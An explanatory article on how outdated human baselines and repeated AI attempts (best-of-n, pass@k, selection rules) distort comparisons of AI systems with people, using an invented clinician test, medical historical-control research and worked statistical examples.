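# Outdated human baselines and repeated attempts in comparisons of AI with people

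## What a comparison between AI and people measures

Researchers and companies often gauge an AI system by comparing its test score with the scores of people who took the same test. Claims that a machine "beats doctors" or "matches expert programmers" usually rest on such a comparison. Human scores are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers tend to collect them once and reuse the average for each new system. An AI system is cheap to run again, and the people running it often give it several attempts or report only its best output. Both habits can distort the result in either direction.

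Suppose a group of clinicians took a test of 100 diagnostic questions in 2024 and averaged 65%. In 2026 a model scores 72% on the same test, and a footnote gives that figure as the best of five runs. We can conclude little from the seven-point gap on these facts alone. Clinicians taking the test in 2026 might average 60% or 75%, and the model's other four runs might have scored 71% or 58%. The real lead could be bigger than seven points, or there might be none.

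### The terms

The clinicians' 65% is a *human baseline*, a human score on a task used for comparison with an AI system's. A baseline becomes *stale* when its date, questions, tools or participants no longer match the conditions of the AI's test. A *concurrent baseline* comes from people who answer the same questions as the AI, in the same period and with the same information.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on who happened to be in the sample, often graduate students or crowdworkers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they put the average for experts in the field at about 70%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a representative sample of adults with at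 least an upper secondary education and report the share the system outscores. Either group is a defensible baseline, but a model could easily score above the representative sample and below the experts with the same answers.

An *attempt* is one complete try that could have been submitted as the answer. Notes that a model makes and discards along the way are part of the same attempt, as a clinician's would be. *Best-of-n* means making n attempts and keeping one, and the *selection rule* is how the tester picks which one to keep. The tester can pick by true score, which requires the answer key; by a check available during the task, such as running a program to see if it works; or by the system's own judgement. The footnote in the invented case almost certainly describes selection by true score, meaning that someone marked all five papers and kept the top one, an advantage no clinician gets.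 "Best of five" can apply to whole papers or to single questions. Keeping the best whole paper raises the score only by the luck that separates one run from another, but counting a question as right if any of five tries got it right can raise it far more.

*Aggregation* combines several answers into one, for instance by majority vote or by taking the median of a crowd. Human scores can be aggregated too, which readers are more likely to miss. Language models appeared to overtake people on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the benchmark's human scores came from. For six of the tasks, the benchmark's creators gave crowdworkers 100 random test questions, admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training, and took the majority vote of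 five. The systems answered the full test. "Human performance" on these tasks therefore meant the combined answers of screened workers, which probably score higher than one worker alone. Other details pushed human figures down. One task paid workers $3.60 an hour. On SQuAD1.1, a separate reading-comprehension test, the markers compared one worker's answer with other workers' answers, which Declerck and colleagues think underestimated people. The best systems beat the human figure on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but it is hard to say which people that figure represents.

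*Superhuman* therefore means only that an AI outperforms a named group of people under named conditions. *Parity* means that AI and human performance are equal, and claiming it takes more evidence than people usually provide. If the model had scored 66%, reporters might have written that it "matched" clinicians. But failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none, and a test of 100 questions can easily miss a difference of five points. Anyone claiming parity has to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as no gap, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

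### What a claim has to name

A claim that an AI beats or matches people is complete only when it specifies the people, the date, the test items, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them. If any of these is missing, two readers can interpret the claim differently.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026) tests web research in Korean. For its human baseline, four native speakers divided 60 questions among themselves. Each question was attempted once, by one person, who had 30 minutes and could use any conventional search engine. In 44 of the 60 attempts, the person ran out of time without giving an answer. The paper therefore presents the result as a measure of what people find within a time limit, and makes no claim about people with unlimited time or help from colleagues. Someone who saw only the low human accuracy would probably draw a much stronger conclusion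 about how hard the questions are.

The time given to people and to AI is hard to compare because it is measured in different units. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the human scores come from the official results of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants get five hours a day for three tasks, while the AI got one response per run. A comparison is also harder to interpret when the people in it use AI tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build working AI agents. The two people who worked on each task could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, and the agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to measure how professionals work now, but "AI versus humans" would be a poor summary of it because the people had help from the same model.

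Many papers leave out the human baseline or the date of the evaluation. Among the language-model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 came with a human baseline and 305 did not. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and found that only 18.4% of those with a readable full text state when the evaluation took place. It also found that the median paper tests a model well behind the best one available at the time, so a reader who takes the result as a verdict on AI in general will tend to underestimate what AI can do.

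Reporting standards have begun to require the missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of uncertainty for the human scores and an account of how the people's test differed from the AI's. It also requires a justification whenever the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. The invented case would not need that justification because the clinicians' figure is an average, even though the model's is its best of five.

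### Where the seven points could come from

The reported gap is a sum of four parts:

*reported gap = true gap under matched conditions + error from the age of the human scores + error from unequal attempts or selection + sampling noise*

The true gap is the average difference a tester would find if the AI and the people took the same test in the same period on the same terms. The age error is the difference between the score comparable people would get now and the score in the old baseline. The error from attempts or selection is any advantage one side gained from having more tries, or from someone picking its best result, its best members or the questions that suited it. Noise is the remaining difference, which comes from the particular sample of questions, clinicians or model runs.

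Suppose someone redoes the invented study. A new group of clinicians averages 68%, and the model's five runs turn out to average 70%. Then the seven points split up as

72 − 65 = (70 − 68) + (68 − 65) + (72 − 70).

Three points came from the age of the human scores and two from keeping the best run, which leaves a lead of two points. That lead is also uncertain because 68 and 70 are both measurements, and how uncertain it is depends on what the scores are meant to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Most people who quote a medical test score care about the wider universe. If the 100 questions are a random draw from it, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Giving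 the AI and the people the same questions cancels some of that error, but probably not enough to make a two-point lead mean much.

The error from repeated attempts is easier to remove than the error from an outdated human baseline. Whoever ran the model five times already has the other four scores and could publish the average, but finding out how clinicians would score today requires recruiting some to take the test.

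Outdated human baselines and repeated attempts can each bias a comparison for or against the AI. An old baseline makes the AI look better than it should if people have since acquired better tools or training. It makes the AI look worse than it should if people would now score lower on the old questions, as might happen when medical guidelines change but the answer key is still based on the earlier ones.

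Selection can just as easily favour people. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for humans, gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, and a single person's accuracy was 80.3%. It then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, along with some others. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 questions was 90.8%. The filter guarantees a human score of at least 75% on every question kept. Because the same answers were used to choose the questions and to calculate the score, a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. Selection has therefore raised the human score against which models are measured. It also raises the human standard in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which takes its human solving times from the five fastest people on each problem of a mathematical programming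 site. Some of those people may have had help from AI, so the times may not be purely human.

None of these terms covers the error from leaked test items, which let a model score higher than it would on questions it has never seen.

### Three questions that need different designs

"Matched conditions" means different things depending on what people want to find out: whether a system can ever do a task, whether it does the task reliably, or whether it does the task better than certain people at equal cost.

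One verified success shows that a system can succeed at a task, even if it failed many times first, as when a model produces a valid proof on its four-hundredth attempt. But the success has to be one that luck is unlikely to produce. Someone guessing among four options will pick the right answer at least once in twenty tries more than 99% of the time. The number of attempts also has to be considered. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows without limit, pass@k becomes the share of tasks on which the system has any chance of success above zero, which is a low bar.

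Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts at the same task, with the failures counted. One success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an imaginary model to show the difference between solving a task once and solving it reliably. The model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks, solves nine of them at least once and never solves the tenth, so 90% of the tasks are solvable. The share it solves dependably is also 90% if it solves those nine on every attempt, but zero if it fails each of them at least once.

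Real systems can come close to the second pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but its success rate on a single attempt was 51.70%, and it solved only 10.93% of the tasks all 20 times. All three figures are correct, and a press release could quote any of them. Claude Opus 5 was much more consistent, with a success rate of 66.50% on a single attempt and 47.53% of tasks solved all 20 times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with five runs per task and found that over two years accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly.

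Capability and reliability can move in opposite directions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good answers), reports that this training often raises the success rate on one attempt while lowering pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This happens because the model settles on one approach and stops trying less promising ones. The guide recommends quoting one-attempt scores for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and always disclosing a switch between them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that the choice between scoring by pass@k, by majority vote or by the average changes what an evaluation measures. How much reliability is enough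 depends on who catches the mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks its work but inadequate on its own.

However often a system succeeds, its results can't show that it is better than people without results from people to compare them with. People might succeed every time, or take half as long. The comparison also has to include cost, which can be a good reason to count the best of several runs (best-of-n), since five runs of a model may cost less than an hour of a clinician's time. This is reasonable if somebody can pick the right run without the answer key and the cost of picking is included. A programmer may have automatic tests that do this for almost nothing. But a doctor who gets five different diagnoses from the same model has to read them all and decide between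 them, which is a good part of the work.

Even careful studies can compare scores that were selected differently. *AppSci-Bench* scored people and agent by the same procedure and gave the people a soft limit of four hours. It reports that the agent trails the stronger human attempt on most tasks. The human figure is the better of two attempts, chosen by true score, while the agent's figure is the average of three successful builds, leaving out any that failed. Taking the better attempt favours the people, leaving out failed builds favours the agent, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

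## How human scores go out of date, and how to check

Comparisons of AI with people can use human scores that are years old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes a chart comparing AI with people on several benchmarks, and two of the human scores in it date from 2023. One is the expert score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the chart shows AI ahead. The other is the human score on GAIA, a test of AI assistants, which the chart lists among the tasks where people still do better. The AI score for GAIA is also from 2023, and AI agents have improved since then, according to a note under the chart.

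### Why an old score stops fitting

The most obvious cause is that people get better. They train with better materials, learn from those who came before them and sometimes study the machines, as professional Go players have done. A baseline measured before the improvement makes the AI look better relative to people than it is.

The questions may also change between the human test and the AI's. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes nearly all of its human baselines from published studies, whose participants did somewhat different versions of the tasks. In its visual recognition task, the new images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would probably score higher with the new images, so using the old human score overstates how well the agents do relative to people. Harder images would have had the opposite effect.

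Human scores can also go out of date when a test is corrected. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. On the revised questions, the scores of six leading models rose by about 30 to 40 points. Anyone who compared those scores with human scores from the uncorrected version would mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the AI.

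When people grade the answers, their standards can drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge chatbots' answers, grew steadily harsher on unchanged models from 2023 to 2024. The shift appeared within individual raters as well as between people who joined at different times, so a change in who was rating can't fully explain it. Such drift would put an AI at a disadvantage if its essays were graded a year after the human ones.

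After a test is published, developers have time to train a model on similar problems and adjust its instructions to suit the format, even if no questions leak. The people in the baseline may be seeing the format for the first time. This favours the AI, although people also prepare for established exams. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI chooses research experiments, reduces the imbalance by paying each of its 24 human experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

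The participants can change even if their description stays the same. "Clinicians" recruited through a teaching hospital in 2024 may be quite different from those recruited through an online panel in 2026. This could bias the comparison for or against the AI, and a reader can't tell which without knowing who took part.

Some baselines were poor from the start. People who are rushed or badly paid tend to score lower than they could, and this may go unnoticed until someone repeats the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested people on 960 questions about images, drawn from ten benchmarks. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they averaged 66.9%. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they averaged 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. Most benchmark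 reports don't show whether the people tested were rushed. The team audited 101 reports and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, reports should state both how long people had and how much they were paid.

Retesting can also produce a lower score. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, the published human score is 98.95%. The highest human score Kang and colleagues obtained was 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Their participants saw the image at a fixed size, could not zoom in, and answered only a sample of the questions, with fewer answer options. The 38-point difference shows how much the conditions of a human test can matter, but it does not measure how far the published score has gone out of date.

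### Unaided people and people as they now work

Changes in tools are harder to deal with because they split the human baseline in two. An unaided baseline measures what people can do by themselves, while an aided baseline measures what they can do with their usual tools, which now often include AI.

*Humanity's First Exam* allowed participants only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and banned language models, web search, calculators and copy-and-paste. An unaided baseline like this ages slowly because new tools cannot affect it, but a baseline for people working with their current tools may go out of date with each new model release.

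*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) let people use any tools they liked, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, but those who handed whole tasks to AI worked 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging its drafts. A baseline from before these tools probably understates what people can do now, except when they hand whole tasks to AI.

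The same instructions can produce a different kind of baseline at a later date. A tester who said nothing about AI in 2021 would have got unaided answers, but repeating the session word for word now will produce a mixture of unaided and AI-assisted answers.

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same access to external tools. That works well for a calculator or a search engine, but less well when the tool is AI, because a person with access to the model being tested can submit its answer. As a compromise, *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coding assistant as the systems they competed with, but required them to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. This makes sense for a test of research judgement, but it doesn't measure how well researchers perform when they are free to ask a model for ideas.

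The right baseline depends on the claim. A hospital deciding whether to replace its clinicians with a model needs to know how well those clinicians diagnose with their usual tools. Someone studying how machine reasoning compares with human reasoning needs the unaided score. An unaided score would be the wrong one for the hospital, even if testers had collected it last week.

### What medicine learned from past patients

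Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can test a new treatment by comparing the patients who receive it with a *historical control*, a group of earlier patients who had the usual care, or by randomly assigning current patients to the new treatment or the usual one. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials*, found six treatments that researchers had tested both ways, in 56 historically controlled trials and 50 randomised ones.

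The new treatment came out ahead in 44 of the 56 historical comparisons (79%) but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Patients who received the treatment did about equally well under both designs. Most of the difference came from the control groups, since past patients had generally done worse than patients randomised to usual care. Adjusting for known differences between patients, where the data allowed it, barely changed the results. Some of the randomised trials were probably too small to detect a real benefit, so error in the historical comparisons probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

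*How Study Design Affects Outcomes in Comparisons of Therapy* (Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, 1989) found less evidence of bias. It analysed 113 reports from 1980, and the average advantage credited to new treatments was similar across designs, except in non-randomised trials that assigned patients to treatments in sequence. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith tested for bias more directly, because they compared designs for the same treatment, while the designs in the 1989 study covered different treatments.

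*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) measured the size of the bias. Researchers planning a randomised trial have to state how well they expect the control group to do, and that expectation is a reasonable stand-in for a historical control. Of 47 control groups in childhood cancer trials, 34 did better than expected, 12 did worse and one did the same. On average, they did 3.8 points better. The new treatments had a median advantage of 2.0 points over the actual control groups, but 6.5 points over the expected results.

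Moroz and colleagues warn against correcting every old control by adding 3.8 points, because individual control groups ranged from 23 points worse than expected to 34 points better. Similarly, even if we knew the average drift in human baselines, we wouldn't know the drift in a particular test.

Historical controls were already becoming less common by the time of the 1982 paper. According to *The Clinical Trial*, 22% of the treatment trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used them in 1974, and none did in 1979. Regulators still accept them in some cases. *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance issued in the United States by the FDA, the drug regulator, restricts them to treatments with a dramatic effect on a disease whose course is highly predictable. It also calls for objective outcomes and a much larger difference than a concurrent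 trial would need. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials Requiring Prolonged Observation*, give the clearest case, a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

A draft from the FDA, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), adds that statistical analysis alone can rarely correct for differences between periods. It gives the example of some genetic disorders that doctors used to diagnose from symptoms and now find earlier with genetic tests. Patients now live longer after diagnosis than they used to, even if a new drug does nothing for them. The draft also tells researchers to choose the control group before the trial starts, and it advises against using outside controls to show that a treatment is no worse than another. European regulators have not yet written specific rules,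 but the EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) sets a target of adopting guidance by the second quarter of 2027.

These rules apply fairly well to AI. A model that scores 95% on clearly marked questions where experts scored 40% resembles the dramatic cure, and a few years of drift would hardly matter. Drift could much more easily erase a five-point lead. The advice against "no worse than" claims applies to claims of parity, because if a model only equals an old human score, a small drift in either direction would make the claim false.

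An old human baseline differs from a historical control in several ways, though. In an AI test, the questions take the place of the patients, and people and models can answer exactly the same ones. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith suspected that much of the bias in historically controlled trials came from differences between past and current patients. An old human baseline on unchanged questions avoids that problem, which makes it better than a historical control. But testers can't randomly assign participants to be clinicians or language models, so even a concurrent baseline depends on which people they recruit.

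The direction of the error is also harder to predict with AI than in medicine. Medical care tends to improve, so comparisons with past patients usually make a new treatment look better than it is, but an old human baseline can easily favour either the AI or the people. Doctors may also have strong reasons to rely on past patients, such as a disease too rare for a trial or a treatment that it would be wrong to withhold, whereas AI testers usually reuse old baselines only because they are short of time or money.

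### Retesting people

The strongest check on an old baseline is to test people again, around the same time as the AI, and replace the old scores with the new ones. The tester should recruit new people by the original criteria, since the original participants may remember the questions, and should state whether the new participants may use AI.

Old scores are still worth keeping as a check on new ones. Peto and colleagues recommend comparing a trial's control group with earlier patients. If the control group did much worse, the trial's positive finding is probably a fluke. Similarly, if a new group of clinicians scores far below an earlier one, the tester should find out whether the new session was rushed before reporting that AI did better.

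### Retesting a few people and linking the rounds

A cheaper check is to retest a small group on some of the old questions. These questions are anchors because they appear in both rounds.

Take the invented clinicians again, and suppose that 50 of them took the 100 questions in 2024 and averaged 65%. In 2026 a tester can afford only 25 new clinicians, and each answers the same 40 of the old questions. They average 67% on these. The 2024 group averaged 64% on the same 40, which means that the anchors were one point harder than the whole test. The new clinicians' estimated score on all 100 questions is therefore

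67 + (65 − 64) = 68%.

The model averaged 70% over its five runs, so its estimated lead is two points.

How certain is that lead? If clinicians' scores on the anchors have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of 25 clinicians has a standard error of 12/√25 = 2.4. Suppose the one-point correction has a standard error of 1.0 and the model's average has one of 0.7. The standard error of the lead is then

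√(2.4² + 1.0² + 0.7²) ≈ 2.7 points.

The 95% interval runs from about three points behind to seven points ahead. Even with 100 new clinicians, the standard error would be 1.7 points, which is too large to confirm a two-point lead. If the model had led by ten points, 25 clinicians would have been enough.

A small retest can miss a real improvement, so merging the new group with the old one whenever they don't differ significantly can make the human baseline too low. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, list this method, "test then pool", among several ways to combine old and new control groups. They warn that none is guaranteed to keep false positives at the intended 5%. In the example, the rise from 64% to 67% is only about one standard error, so the tester would merge the groups. The estimated baseline would fall to 66%,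 and the model's lead would double to four points.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and tuned the AI system to the first ratings before the second round. They also included the same human-written idea in both rounds as an anchor. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the anchor's ratings. However, the anchor's rating had risen by only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This estimate is too imprecise to show how large the drift was, and there may have been none.

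### When linking goes wrong

Linking assumes that relative skill does not depend on how difficult the questions are. If the new clinicians are better than the old ones, they have to be better by the same amount on easy and hard questions. This can't be literally true of percentages, because a group at 98% has no room to gain five points. Test designers therefore often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and assume that

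log-odds of a correct answer = skill of the person − difficulty of the question.

Under this formula, the difference between two people is the same on every question. In the example above, this has no practical effect on the estimate, which is still about 68%.

Now suppose the assumption is false. Half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard. The 2024 clinicians got 80% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, averaging 65%. The 2026 clinicians have better reference tools, which help mainly with rare diseases, and they would get 82% and 62%, averaging 72%. If all the anchors are easy, the tester sees a gain of two points, estimates a baseline of 67% and reports that the model, which scored 70%, is three points ahead when it is actually two points behind. If all the anchors are hard, the tester sees a gain of 12 points, estimates a baseline of 77% and reports that the model is seven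 points behind.

With easy anchors, the estimate would still be below 68% even if the tester used log-odds. Recruiting more clinicians would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. The tester could fix this by choosing anchors from the whole range of difficulty and comparing the gain on easy questions with the gain on hard ones.

An unchanged AI model can also serve as a reference point when the questions differ between rounds. If it scored 55% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, the new ones are probably easier, and the old human score should go up before anyone compares it with a newer model's. ForecastBench, a test of forecasting, makes a similar adjustment. The method corrects for changes in the questions but not for changes in people.

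Linking also needs people and AI to find the same questions difficult. Romero and colleagues argue that there is enough evidence of this, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty. Kang and colleagues give reason for caution with their results on questions that strong models answered correctly and most people missed even with unlimited viewing time. Three of the ten benchmarks supplied 76% of these questions but only 30% of the whole set, and the researchers suspect that many of the targets were too small for people to make out on the screen. If a new round had more questions like these, people's scores would fall while the unchanged model's score might stay the same, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the questions were no harder. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, comparing against unchanged models did remove the drift in ratings, but the raters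 there had become harsher towards all the models, and linking works in that situation.

### With no new data

If researchers can't retest people, they can still calculate how much people would need to have improved for the claim to fail. This is called a tipping-point calculation.

In the invented case, the model's average of 70% is five points above the 2024 baseline. If clinicians have improved by five points since then, the lead is gone. It stops being statistically clear well before that. Suppose that the clinicians' scores on the full test had a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 50 clinicians then has a standard error of 10/√50 = 1.4, and the standard error of the lead is √(1.4² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.6. A lead has to be at least 1.96 × 1.6 ≈ 3.1 points to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level. The tipping point is therefore

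5 − 3.1 = 1.9 points.

An improvement of two points in two years is quite plausible, so the claim about today's clinicians is weak. To erase the lead, the average clinician would have to reach a score that only about three in ten reached in 2024. That is a bigger change, but better tools could produce it. The calculation applies only to these 100 questions, and a claim about medical questions in general would be even less certain.

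The GPQA comparison looks much stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives OpenAI's o3 model a December 2024 score of 87.7%, against the roughly 70% that Romero and colleagues report for experts. Experts would have to improve by about 18 points for the claim to fail. That seems unlikely without AI help, so the baseline's age is probably not a serious problem for a claim about unaided experts. But the published and repeated human scores on V\* differ by more than twice that much, so someone who doubts the GPQA claim should first check how the experts were tested, and then how long ago.

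The same calculation works in reverse for a claim that people are still ahead. It then shows how far the old baseline would have to overstate what people can do now for the claim to be wrong.

### An old baseline as a fixed yardstick

One reply is that a human baseline is only there to measure AI progress, so it doesn't have to be up to date. A ruler is useful because it stays the same length. Romero and colleagues point out that many units of measurement rest on agreement, including the metre, which was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They see no objection in principle to building scales for AI around human reference points.

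This is a good argument for keeping old baselines. If one model scores 60% and its successor scores 80% on the same questions under the same conditions, the gain is 20 points whether clinicians now average 65% or 75%. An old baseline can also support a claim that specifies when people were tested, such as that a model has passed the average of the clinicians tested in 2024. Claiming that it has passed the average of today's clinicians requires the checks above.

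When AI is improving quickly, an outdated human baseline may make little difference to the date at which AI overtakes people. If models gain ten points a year on a test and people have gained three points in total since the baseline was measured, models overtake people only about four months after they pass the old score. An outdated baseline matters much more when progress has slowed, or when someone has to decide now whether to rely on the model instead of a clinician.

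A yardstick also needs questions and marking that stay the same, and the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed both the test and the scores. A chart meant only to track progress could use a line at 65% without labelling it "human". Most readers will take a line labelled "human" to mean people today, so the label should give the group, the year and the tools, as in "50 clinicians, 2024, no AI".

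## How repeated attempts raise an AI's score

A comparison is unfair if the AI gets ten attempts at each question and people get one, even if the human baseline is recent. The advantage from extra attempts is easier to estimate than the drift in a human baseline because it mostly follows from arithmetic. It depends on the number of attempts, how much they differ from one another, and how someone chooses among them.

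### At least one success

Take a task that a system either passes or fails. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of failure is 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7^10 chance, or about 3%, of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is about 97%. Comparing that figure with the score of people who tried once makes the system look much more reliable than it is, because it fails 70% of single attempts.

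Nobody knows p exactly, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. They could make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made 200 attempts at each task and used all of them. If c of n attempts succeeded and someone draws k of the n at random, the chance of drawing only failures is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimate for one task is therefore

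pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

and the score for the whole test is the average over tasks. Suppose that 4 of 20 attempts succeeded and we want pass@5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts from 20, and 4,368 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 72%.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It underestimates the AI's score on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

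### Easy tasks and hard ones

A system's average success rate isn't enough to calculate its pass@k on a whole test. Suppose a system averages 30% because it succeeds 58% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the rest. After ten attempts it has solved nearly all of the easier tasks but only 18% of the harder ones. Its pass@10 is 59%, compared with 97% for a system that succeeds 30% of the time on every task.

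The general formula, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it, is

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k over all the tasks.

When tasks vary in difficulty, the share an AI system can be expected to solve at least once in two or more attempts is always lower than on a test with the same average success rate and equally difficult tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how much this variation slows the gain from further attempts. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, each further attempt halves it. But the score on a test with enough very hard tasks improves much more slowly, because those tasks stay unsolved long after the system has solved the easy ones. If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected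 share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% unsolved, and halving that takes another 11. If every task had a 50% chance instead, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%.

The effect can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a small model, Gemma-2B, up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If the problems had all been equally hard, it would have solved about 86% with 10,000 attempts.

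### The best of several graded scores

Many tests give a score on a scale instead of a pass or a fail. If a system's scores vary from run to run in the bell shape of a normal distribution, the best of n independent runs will on average be above the mean by

- 0.56 standard deviations for n = 2,
- 1.16 for n = 5,
- 1.54 for n = 10,
- 2.51 for n = 100.

Going from 10 runs to 100 adds less than going from one run to ten.

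If a system is exactly as good as the median person, and its scores vary as much between runs as people's scores vary between individuals, its best run out of ten will typically be 1.54 standard deviations above the median, near the 94th percentile of people. A company could truthfully report that score, and readers would mistake an average system for an expert.

The assumption of equal spread matters a great deal because runs of one model on the same questions may well vary much less than people do. If they vary a third as much, the best of ten runs lands near the 70th percentile of human scores. Estimating the error from selecting the best run therefore requires knowing the standard deviation between runs.

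Published figures are often enough to estimate how much of a model's best score is due to luck. Suppose a model averages 70% over five runs of a test of 100 diagnostic questions, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The standard deviation between runs is then 0.7 × √5, or about 1.6 points. The best of five runs should be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, which here is 1.16 × 1.6 ≈ 1.8 points. If the model's best run scored 72%, two points above its average, that is about what luck would produce.

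### Similar attempts and imperfect choices

The best of ten attempts is worth less if the attempts resemble one another, because then there is less to choose from. It is also worth less if whoever chooses can't tell which attempt is best. For normally distributed scores, the two effects combine simply:

gain = r × √(1 − ρ) × the expected maximum.

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts, and r is the correlation between the selector's ratings and the true quality of the attempts it compares. For ten attempts with ρ = 0.75 and r = 0.5, the gain falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.39. The median system would score near the 65th percentile instead of the 94th.

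How much a user gains from repeated attempts depends on how well the selector picks a correct one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a coding model made 16 attempts at each software problem. Picking one at random solved 39.6% of the problems, while picking with the answer key would have solved 65.6%, a difference of 26 points. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing with the tests that determined the score raised it to 77.5%. Choosing the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability achieved only about a sixth of that gain, for a score of 44.5%.

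Newer models can judge their own work much better. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that makes three to five attempts at a task, compares them in pairs without seeing the answer key, and submits the one it rates highest. Its score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and from 71.5% to 79.8% on 400 problems from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The BrowseComp gain was about 70% of what the model would have gained by always choosing the best of its three attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the same method added only 1.1 points.

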